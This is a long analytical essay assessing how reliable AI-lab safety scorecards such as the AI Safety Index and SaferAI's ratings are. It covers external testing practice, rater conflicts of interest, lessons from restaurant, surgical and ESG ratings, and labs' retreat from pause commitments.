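The labs may be converging on a modest standard, in which a lab invites a few specialist organizations to test an unreleased model for two or three weeks, then controls what the public learns from their work before the release. This describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind fairly well. Meta may be similar, though it hasn't disclosed how long its testers had or what they may publish. All three labs capped testers' usage, but at higher limits than customers get. All three also used Apollo, which had worked on Anthropic's models in 2025.

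OpenAI and Anthropic both earned a C+ in Risk Assessment, but with very different amounts of outside testing, so the shared grade adds little support for the view that their practices are converging.

More than half of the labs in the July 2026 Index do not meet even the modest standard. Meta has started reporting outside tests, and xAI and Z.ai have stopped, at least for now.

The labs look the same in the Index on independent review of their own evaluations, because the three editions that covered it recorded none at any lab, though they missed METR's work at Anthropic. If the large American labs settle on a stronger common practice, it may come from repeated assessments like METR's pilot at four of them in early 2026. Such assessments don't depend on a short testing window before each launch.

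## How reliable are the grades?

The grades can separate the leading labs from the trailing ones, but they can't reliably rank labs that are close together. Their main weakness is that raters mostly rely on what labs choose to disclose and can rarely check it.

### What public evidence can't show

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify labs' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also has trouble telling a lab that does little from a lab that discloses little. A lab could have much more external testing than it discloses. If a government institute tested a model for a month and neither side mentioned it, the lab would look the same in the Index as one that had let nobody in. A lab can usually choose to reveal that a test took place even when the findings are secret, as OpenAI did.

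The shortage of evidence also affects what the institute measures. It designed its indicators around practices where it could find meaningful differences between companies. For instance, it doesn't rate spending on protecting model weights, because labs rarely disclose it.

Labs' own definitions can also enter the record unchecked. OpenAI gives all its outside assessors free usage credits, but it told the institute that neither it nor the assessors consider these a financial incentive, so it could list METR as having no financial ties. That seems reasonable, since the assessors mainly use the credits for the evaluations, but a lab with a much looser definition of a financial tie could have given the same answer.

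SaferAI scores only safety frameworks, partly because companies publish very different amounts and counting everything could favor the larger ones. The Index also draws on system cards, research papers and blog posts, so it may have this bias. But scoring only frameworks means taking companies' promises at face value. Stelling and colleagues illustrate the problem with xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI's draft framework also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber evaluations. The final version, published in August 2025, left those thresholds out.

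xAI still scored 16%, close to the median of 18%. That may be a fair description of the document, but it says little about whether xAI will do what the document promises. SaferAI's criteria also check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company could score well for promising third-party audits and then pick auditors without the expertise or independence to do them properly.

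Grades also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 framework, but Anthropic released a new version in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* notes that reviewers finished scoring the July 2025 edition before xAI released Grok 4, so the company's grade couldn't reflect the missing model card.

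### Where the scorecards disagree

Five labs appear in all three of the main scorecards.

| Lab | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | D | F |

Anthropic comes first every time, though in December 2025 it shared its letter grade with OpenAI. The order below it varies. SaferAI puts Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. (SaferAI cites a version of AI Lab Watch in which Google DeepMind had 20%.)

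Stelling and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the scorecards measure. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modeling risks and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI gives less credit than firm commitments. AI Lab Watch and the Index also consider research output and model cards, where Google DeepMind does better. The researchers conclude that the scorecards complement rather than contradict each other.

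This explains the big difference in Meta's scores well, but the order of the two companies means very little. SaferAI scores each of its 65 criteria on a percentage scale with fixed steps, and a criterion of average weight makes up about 1.5% of the total. Raising a company's score on such a criterion by one step, from 25% to 50%, adds about 0.4 points overall. Three such judgments would erase a one-point lead, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about the boundaries between steps.

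The Index's Safety Frameworks domain offers a partial check, because it covers the same kind of document and uses SaferAI's structure. In July 2026, its reviewers put the two companies in the opposite order, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, which might explain the reversal, but the result is also consistent with the two being nearly tied on written commitments.

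Reviewers within the Index also disagree with each other. In the governance domain, some wrote that there was "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported any whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at these labs. One reviewer could therefore treat the lack of evidence as a gap, and another as mildly good news. Reviewers may well differ in the same way over labs with no recorded outside testing.

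At SaferAI, one researcher first scored the criteria on risk governance, and another scored all the rest. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This process makes the scores more consistent across companies, but it can't show how much a separate team's scores would have differed.

### Shared sources

Agreement between the scorecards is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share evidence and indicators. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute its evidence on companies' frameworks, and the institute also used SaferAI's indicators, though the grading was separate. If SaferAI had overlooked a passage in a framework, the Index's reviewers might have missed it too.

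In the Existential Safety domain, the institute used AI Lab Watch's record of labs' safety research, adding newer work and companies that AI Lab Watch hadn't covered. SaferAI also cites AI Lab Watch on xAI's missing thresholds.

If reviewers weight the indicators in each domain equally, the borrowed material affects about 21% of a lab's overall grade in the Index. This share consists of the whole Safety Frameworks domain (one sixth of the grade) and one of the four Existential Safety indicators (one twenty-fourth).

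The Index's evidence on external testing doesn't have this problem, because the institute collects it from labs' documents and its own survey. But no other active scorecard records external tests in the same detail, so a mistake in the Index's record could easily go unnoticed.

### How precise the scores are

OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026 because its overall score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but the company kept its C. The July scorecard shows a downward arrow for OpenAI and none for Google DeepMind.

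A small change in the reviewers' grades would have prevented OpenAI's fall. Suppose four reviewers graded one of the domains. If two of them had given OpenAI a C+ there instead of a C, its overall score would have been about 0.025 higher, enough for a C+. Since December, the institute had also changed the panel and added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use. OpenAI's lower grade therefore doesn't show that its practices got worse.

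Readers can't work out the margin of error, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and reports only averages. As a rough estimate, if five reviewers graded each domain and their grades had a standard deviation of half a letter, the standard error would be about 0.22 for a domain and 0.09 for the overall score. The overall error would then be three times the size of OpenAI's drop, and larger still if some reviewers were consistently stricter than others across domains.

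On these assumptions, Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is probably real, while Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful. The institute could settle the question by publishing how many reviewers graded each domain and how widely their grades varied, without saying who gave which grade. This would protect the reviewers almost as well as the current policy.

### Mistakes in the July 2026 report

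The Future of Life Institute made several mistakes in the report itself:

- In the text of its results, it gives OpenAI a C+, but in the table beside it OpenAI has a C.
- It says that no company scored above a C- in Existential Safety. The highest grade in the table is a D+.
- It refers to eight companies and then names nine. The Future of Life Institute has the right number in the web version.
- In the survey appendix, it introduces the questions on external testing with an old list of models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mention newer models in their answers. Meta names no model, so a reader could easily take its answers to be about Llama 4.
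- It prints Google DeepMind's answer about changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations in OpenAI's column as well, so OpenAI's own answer is missing.
- It overlooks Meta when it calls OpenAI the only lab to disclose how its external tests related to internal deployment.

Most of these errors probably didn't affect the grades. Reviewers worked from the grading sheets, where Meta's answer on timing is correct. The misplaced OpenAI answer could have mattered more, because reviewers also received the survey results and might have seen the same error. Even if they didn't, readers of the report can't tell whether OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 after its final tests.

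Gaps in the grading sheets are more serious because the reviewers relied on those sheets. The sheets left out METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which could have changed how the reviewers saw the company. To its credit, the institute publishes its evidence and the survey answers at length and invites corrections, so outsiders can find such mistakes.

### The raters' own interests

The Future of Life Institute calls the Index impartial, but it also campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades help its case. When it published the July 2025 edition, its president, Max Tegmark, said the findings showed that self-regulation wasn't working and that legally binding standards were the only solution. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Tegmark complaining that American AI companies are less regulated than restaurants and lobby against binding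 standards. In February 2026, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state safety rules.

Some of the institute's campaigning enters the Index directly. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until experts agree it is safe. According to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), the institute itself recruited public figures to sign that statement. Another indicator records whether a lab answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in the Information Sharing domain equally, these two would make up 3.3% of the overall grade, compared with 2.8% for pre-deployment external testing. Giving them more weight than testing is hard to justify because, although answering the survey at least gives reviewers more evidence, a lab can have excellent safety practices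 and still reject a ban.

The institute's main safeguard is using outside experts as graders. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it gives them fixed descriptions of each grade. But Axios points out that several panelists are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. For example, Sneha Revanur runs an advocacy group for AI regulation, and David Krueger has called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

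A panel worried about AI risks will probably grade every lab strictly, which affects the letter grades more than the ranking. It might also be harsher on labs whose leaders dismiss those risks, as reviewers said Mistral's do. The reviewers choose the grades, but the institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI is among those rated, was an early supporter of the institute (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). There is no obvious sign that his support helped xAI, which got an F overall in July 2026.

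SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company that then came third of twelve in SaferAI's ratings, with 24%. G42 did especially well in risk governance, where its 38% was second only to Anthropic's 49%. This could have happened without favoritism, because SaferAI presumably based its advice on its own idea of a good framework, and a framework that followed that advice would do well against SaferAI's criteria.

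Stelling and colleagues disclose this work in two footnotes. They also publish a score, supporting quotes, reasons and suggestions for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, more than 100,000 words in all. Anyone who suspects that SaferAI was generous to G42 can therefore check its reasoning line by line, which isn't possible with the Index's grades. It would be better still if someone outside SaferAI scored G42.

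### Replies from the labs and critics

Labs have said little in public about whether particular grades are right. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated response. The other six companies didn't immediately respond.

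Mistral, which came last in July 2026, made a more substantial objection when it told Axios that the Index penalizes labs that publish their models' weights. It argued that businesses using such models can add the safety controls they need, and that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

Mistral has a point about scrutiny, because the indicator for external testing covers only access before release and gives no credit for letting anyone study the weights afterward. One Current Harms indicator also covers whether a lab stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, and stopping them is very hard once the weights are public.

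But openness explains only part of Mistral's result. An open-weight lab can still invite testers before release, publish a safety framework and answer a survey. Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, but the institute still found none in 2026.

Some criticism comes from the raters themselves. One of the Index's own reviewers said that the Current Harms domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because benchmarks miss problems such as self-harm linked to chatbots. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades. Anthropic's 34% therefore shows how far its framework is from those industries' standards, rather than whether it passed or failed.

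### What an auditor could check

A rater with access to private information could answer many of the questions that scorecards leave open. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts verify labs' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. Auditors would get secure access to material such as model internals, training details and governance records, and would be able to interview staff. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, not just its public products.

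The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavier reliance on information from the company | Recommended starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
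| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and wider coverage of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor with this kind of access to external testing could settle most of the doubts about the Index's record. Contracts would show whether a lab paid its testers and what they were allowed to publish. Access logs would show which version of the model each tester had and for how long, not just the longest period. The auditor could also compare testers' original reports with the lab's summaries to see whether the lab had played down bad results. The auditor would also find unannounced tests, but might have to keep the details private.

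Brundage and colleagues also want stronger protections for independence than the current scorecards have. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between labs and auditing firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would make it harder for labs to shop around for a friendly auditor. Labs could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Audit findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, which would address the problem of outdated grades. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate body to oversee the auditors.

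Many of the authors work in the same small field as the raters and testers. They include two SaferAI researchers, staff of METR and Apollo Research, and Robert Trager, who sits on the Index's panel. Some of their organizations could gain work or influence if auditing became standard, so they have a stake in the proposal too. Its central claim, that outsiders need private information to judge a lab, still seems right.

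However, private access makes the result harder for readers to check. When METR assessed the automation of AI research at Anthropic, for example, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Scorecards based on public documents are easier to check because anyone can look up the sources. A scorecard could combine the two approaches by recording the assurance level that a lab's latest audit reached and giving the lab credit for it.

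## What have public ratings done to companies in other industries?

AI scorecards are meant to change labs' behavior as well as describe it, but there are so few leading labs that researchers have almost no ungraded ones for comparison. Other industries offer better evidence, because economists and sociologists have studied public ratings of restaurants, surgeons and large companies for decades. The ratings often changed the behavior of those rated, though not always for the better.

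SaferAI doesn't use this research in its case for rating labs. Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, and they cite four works. Two are about how a company's social record helps it attract staff, and one is an encyclopedia entry on naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth is a 1997 study of contraceptive knowledge and use among Nigerian adolescents, presumably a citation error. Research on recruitment may show that job seekers care about a company's reputation, but it doesn't show that companies respond to bad grades.

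### Restaurant hygiene cards

The most famous success story is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. From January 1998, county inspectors gave every restaurant a card after its next hygiene inspection. The card showed an A for scores of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the numerical score for anything lower. Some cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card, while others left the choice to the owner for months.

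Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that compulsory display of hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and that optional display raised them by 3.9%. The cards may have given owners a financial reason to improve. Sales tax records showed that before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and lowered it by 1% at C restaurants.

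But higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner. Every restaurant received a card, so Jin and Leslie mainly had to compare scores before and after the change, and inspectors' behavior could have changed too. After the cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

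They therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors couldn't manipulate. They compared admissions for food-related digestive illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for digestive illness unrelated to food. Compulsory cards appeared to cut food-related admissions by 20%. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants could explain only part of the fall.

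Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grading since this result was published, and people cited it in 61% of the policy debates identified by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They reproduced the result but rejected the explanation. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch, and cases were already falling before the cards arrived. In Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, reported salmonella cases per person fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced cards in 1998, and found about the same estimated effect.

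Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the Los Angeles policy might have influenced its neighbors. But that influence wouldn't easily explain why cases fell more in Orange County than in Los Angeles, or why they began falling two years before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Ho and colleagues' argument seems stronger.

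The cards may still have prevented some illness. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho and colleagues found that improved methods couldn't reliably detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most of the hospital admissions. They did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably did respond to the cards. But without the hospital data, it is much harder to tell how much the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens.

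Inspectors' scoring has also caused problems in restaurant grading. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) summarizes the main problems as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring between inspectors in New York.

### Surgeons' report cards

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But surgeons often know things about a patient that the statisticians don't, so they can still improve their rates by turning away the riskiest cases.

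Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found a way to tell whether surgeons were operating better or being more selective about their patients. Most bypass operations are planned, so surgeons have time to select patients. A heart attack is an emergency, and almost everyone who survives the first moments goes to a hospital, usually the nearest one available. The researchers therefore tracked elderly heart attack patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program, whether or not they had surgery. They also tracked elderly bypass patients, and compared trends in the two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994.

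Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital use in the year before surgery, a measure of how ill they already were, fell by between 3.7% and 5.3%. Heart attack patients showed no such fall, so the population as a whole wasn't getting healthier. Surgeons in the two states performed more bypass operations on heart attack patients, but the whole increase was among those who hadn't been in the hospital the year before.

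The sicker patients did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of further heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, since deaths among sicker patients rose significantly in only one of the two main analyses. Healthier patients gained slightly, and hospital spending rose for both groups.

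One clear benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, where care was probably better. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they couldn't tell whether surgeons and hospitals later improved enough to make up for the early harm.

Earlier studies of New York had found dramatic improvements, but they looked mostly at patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away people who would have benefited, the death rate in the operating room can fall while more people die overall. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

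### Ratings of large companies

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices are closer to the AI scorecards because they combine many practices of a large organization into one grade. KLD Research & Analytics, one of the pioneers, began rating big American companies for socially conscious investors in the early 1990s.

*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), a post by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies gave less to charity after KLD rated them as generous. KLD gave this rating to companies that donated at least 1.5% of their pretax profits. Those that received it cut their giving by about a quarter, from more than 2% of profits on average to about 1.5%. KLD had hoped that companies with poor ratings would try to catch up, but those it rated and found less generous didn't change their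 giving in response.

Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers worried about looking careless with shareholders' money and about attracting more scrutiny. Analysts and institutional investors did eventually penalize companies with favorable ratings. Companies may instead have learned how little they needed to give, since their average giving fell to almost exactly KLD's threshold. A drift back toward the average is a less likely explanation, because the two groups had differed for many years before the ratings began.

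KLD's environmental ratings had more encouraging results. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) compared toxic emissions from rated and unrated companies and looked at how many of each company's peers had ratings. Companies often cut their emissions more when a larger share of their peers had ratings, and even some unrated companies did so. The pattern depended on whether a company's own rating was good or bad, and often on competition and regulation in its industry, according to the summary in Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*. Emissions are a physical outcome rather than another score from the same rater, but these results are associations, so some other pressure on an industry could have contributed to both the ratings and the cuts.

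### When raters disagree

A company that wants a better ESG rating may not know what to improve, because rating agencies often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlation between any two agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Different agencies' credit ratings have a correlation of about 0.99. Credit agencies all try to predict whether a borrower will default, whereas ESG agencies have to decide what good performance means.

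Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why the agencies disagreed. Differences in how the agencies measured the same thing accounted for 56% of the disagreement. For instance, one agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of labor lawsuits. Differences in which topics they covered accounted for 38%, and differences in weighting for only 6%, so agreeing on weights would barely reduce the disagreement.

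Some of the disagreement came from a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores.

Berg and colleagues argue that conflicting ratings give companies less reason to improve, because companies can't tell which actions investors will reward. That is plausible, but their study measures how much ratings disagree and doesn't test how companies respond. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a single standard rating because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

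### What made ratings work

Ratings seem to work best when somebody acts on them at the right moment. For example, *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after hygiene scores for San Francisco restaurants appeared on Yelp, a website people use to choose where to eat, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second one.

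Grades can also influence the people being graded. Kolstad (2013) studied Pennsylvania's report cards for surgeons and separated the surgeons' response to profit from their desire to perform well. Information that was new to surgeons but unrelated to patient demand led to a response four times as large as the response to profit incentives. Private feedback may still not be enough. The blog Healthcare Economist (2012), drawing on two studies, concluded that report cards improve quality only when the public can see them, but that public report cards also encourage surgeons to select patients.

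Companies also have to be able to improve. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, hypothesized that poor ratings would have the most effect on companies that could improve cheaply or expected to gain a lot from it. Los Angeles restaurants met both conditions. Inspectors deducted two points for a dirty toilet and five for food at the wrong temperature, and owners could fix such problems quickly, then pay $161 for another inspection. Scores had largely stopped rising by the second quarter of 1998. Surgeons can't become more skillful that quickly, but they can immediately start turning down risky patients.

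Raters also need to measure something close to the outcome they care about, in a way that the people they rate can't easily distort. Death rates are important, but surgeons influenced which patients counted toward them. Leslie similarly told Stanford GSB in an interview (2005) that customers want different things from a health insurer, and that insurers might change their behavior to get the best grade even if the criteria were the wrong ones.

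Inspection makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result. County health inspectors check restaurant kitchens at random times, whereas ESG agencies rely heavily on reports in which companies largely choose what to include. Even after an inspection, some results go unpublished if disclosure is voluntary. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to an online grade in Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to take part in grading. When display was optional in Los Angeles, restaurants with worse grades didn't have significantly smaller revenue gains than A restaurants. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing grade card to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet.

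Distinguishing real improvement from better reporting or gaming usually requires data that the rater didn't use. A company's rating can rise just because it publishes more about what it already does, while its emissions or accidents stay the same. Gaming changes behavior, but it improves the score more than the outcome, as when surgeons avoid sick patients. Researchers detected this by following patients who never had surgery. The best evidence that restaurants had become cleaner came from hospital data, though the salmonella outbreak later cast doubt on it.

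AI scorecards clearly meet only one of these conditions: labs could improve their external testing without a scientific breakthrough, for example by giving testers a helpful-only model, more time or more freedom to publish. It is less obvious who would reward a lab for a better grade. External testing is also several steps removed from preventing harm, and raters can't check their grades against a count of catastrophes the way economists checked hygiene scores against hospital admissions. Raters also rely mostly on disclosure rather than inspection. If labs respond as other companies have, the earliest changes will probably be fuller disclosures and longer lists of testers. Evidence from the testers themselves will be needed to show whether the testing has improved.

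## Has public ranking changed what AI labs do?

Public ranking has probably led labs to disclose more about their outside testing. The evidence that it has changed the testing itself is much weaker. Meanwhile, four leading labs have weakened a more demanding safety promise, to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

### How a grade is supposed to change a practice

Raters hope for a race to the top, in which labs improve their safety practices to avoid looking worse than their rivals. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who told IEEE Spectrum that the first AI Safety Index was meant to give companies incentives to improve, not to shame them. He hoped executives would treat the Index as universities treat the U.S. News rankings, which they may dislike but still try to climb.

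Spelled out, the argument has six steps:

1. A rater publishes grades that let readers compare labs.
2. People the lab depends on see the grades and believe them.
3. Some of them act. Staff might join a higher-ranked rival, customers might buy elsewhere, investors might ask awkward questions, and regulators might look at the lab more closely.
4. The lab's leaders notice or expect this, and work out which practices would raise the grade.
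5. They change a practice because that costs less than living with the bad grade.
6. Rivals that now look worse follow.

The third step is doubtful for AI labs. University rankings matter because applicants use them to decide where to study, and labs have no obvious equivalent to those applicants. Safety-minded researchers with several job offers may be the closest. A business choosing a coding tool probably cares more about price and performance than about safety testing.

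The fourth step is a particular problem for external testing. Even raising a lab's pre-deployment testing grade from F to A would probably do little for its overall score, and an executive who wanted a better overall grade could find easier ways to get it.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI list four possible benefits of rating labs, of which reputational pressure is only one. Comparing labs can also show what is feasible, because if one lab hires third-party auditors, its rivals can't easily call the idea impractical. Detailed scores can help each lab see what to fix, and the results can help regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build on the models.

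These other benefits don't depend on embarrassing labs. A lab's policy team could adopt a good suggestion from SaferAI even if no customer or journalist had seen the score. But Stelling and colleagues don't claim to have shown that labs improve. They say whether labs do so depends on competition and regulatory pressure, which their study doesn't cover.

### More answers to the survey

The most visible change is in which companies answer the AI Safety Index's survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first answered for the December 2025 edition, and Meta for the July 2026 edition. Tegmark told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first, and that more than half of them taking part in 2026 "shows that they care".

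Labs' answers to the Index's questions are weak evidence that public ranking has changed their safety practices. Five of eight labs answered in December and five of nine in July, and the count stayed at five because Meta started answering and xAI stopped. Answering also earns credit on one of the Index's indicators, so a lab can raise its grade slightly without changing its safety practices. Some answers were incomplete, as Anthropic and Meta both left blank questions about the terms their testers work under.

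The labs' survey answers have still made useful facts public, such as when Meta's and OpenAI's outside tests finished. The survey has also produced information about whistleblowing policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one, while Google DeepMind and Meta have either described theirs in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

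This is good evidence that labs will answer questions when asked. It's less clear how much the grades contributed, since some labs might have given the same answers to a researcher who wasn't ranking them. The grades probably helped, though, because labs that didn't answer risked a lower public score.

Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". This is plausible, because someone at a lab has to find out whether its testers finished before broad internal use in order to answer the survey, and that person may realize the answer looks bad. But Tegmark runs the organization whose influence is in question, and he didn't name a lab or a practice that had changed.

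xAI's withdrawal shows how easily a lab can leave the race. Its overall grade fell from D to F and its rank from fourth to seventh in the edition it ignored. The lost answers may have contributed, but reviewers had plenty of other complaints, including reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. xAI's reasons for not answering aren't public. It is now part of SpaceX, so the reason could be as mundane as a reorganization.

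### Did the Index change Meta?

If ranking has influenced any lab, it is most likely Meta. After two editions with no recorded outside testing, Meta named eight organizations, answered the survey for the first time and rose from sixth place to fourth.

It also published a new safety framework in April 2026 and promised in it to publish a model spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. One of the Index's indicators covers such documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish them. This is what we would expect from SaferAI's point about feasibility, since the lab's rivals had already shown it could be done.

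But other explanations fit at least as well. Meta's new framework is dated April 7, thirteen days before the institute sent out its survey. The 2026 survey therefore can't have prompted it, though the 2025 grades could have. California's requirement to publish a framework had taken effect in January. The institute itself notes that five labs, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

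Its reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. That change could explain the testers, the framework and the survey answers. But the new managers might also have cared about the company's poor grades, and there isn't enough public evidence to separate the two explanations.

If Meta did hope for a better grade, the reward was small. Its Risk Assessment grade rose from D to D+.

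### The retreat from pause promises

The strongest evidence that labs are not competing to be safer is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute gives the details in the July 2026 edition of its scorecard.

Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own if necessary, but it now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. Under the April 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it may justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the decision, in addition to the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy.

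A clause in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements in light of the risks that other developers' models already pose. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers'. How much protection the last condition guarantees therefore depends on the other developers' safeguards.

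One reviewer said that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments.

The labs have a serious argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a more careful lab may prevent little extra harm by holding back its own, while losing money and influence. But every lab can reason this way, so when one weakens its standard, others have a reason to weaken theirs. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards collectively, a result the Index's reviewers called a "race to the bottom".

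The labs' more recent statements have the same weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that a slowdown or pause in frontier work should be available as an option. The head of Google DeepMind has likewise said he would back a pause. These proposals all depend on many well-funded companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms. A race to the top needs someone to go first, and none of the three committed to doing so.

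The retreat is good evidence that ranking couldn't hold labs to their most demanding promises, but weak evidence about smaller ones, such as giving external testers more time. A pause could lose a lab billions of dollars and its place at the frontier, whereas another week for testers costs very little. Public grades might be strong enough to influence decisions about testing time but far too weak to influence decisions about pausing. The labs might also have retreated further if nobody had been grading them.

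The Index didn't penalize the retreat much either. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition that criticized it for walking back its promise. The rest of its framework is more detailed than its rivals', so the grade may be fair. But an executive at another lab could reasonably conclude that a lab can drop a pause promise without serious consequences.

### Laws, governments and customers

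METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2023, before any of the three main scorecards came out. Scorecards therefore can't have started outside testing at those two labs, though they might have helped to keep it going or improved its terms.

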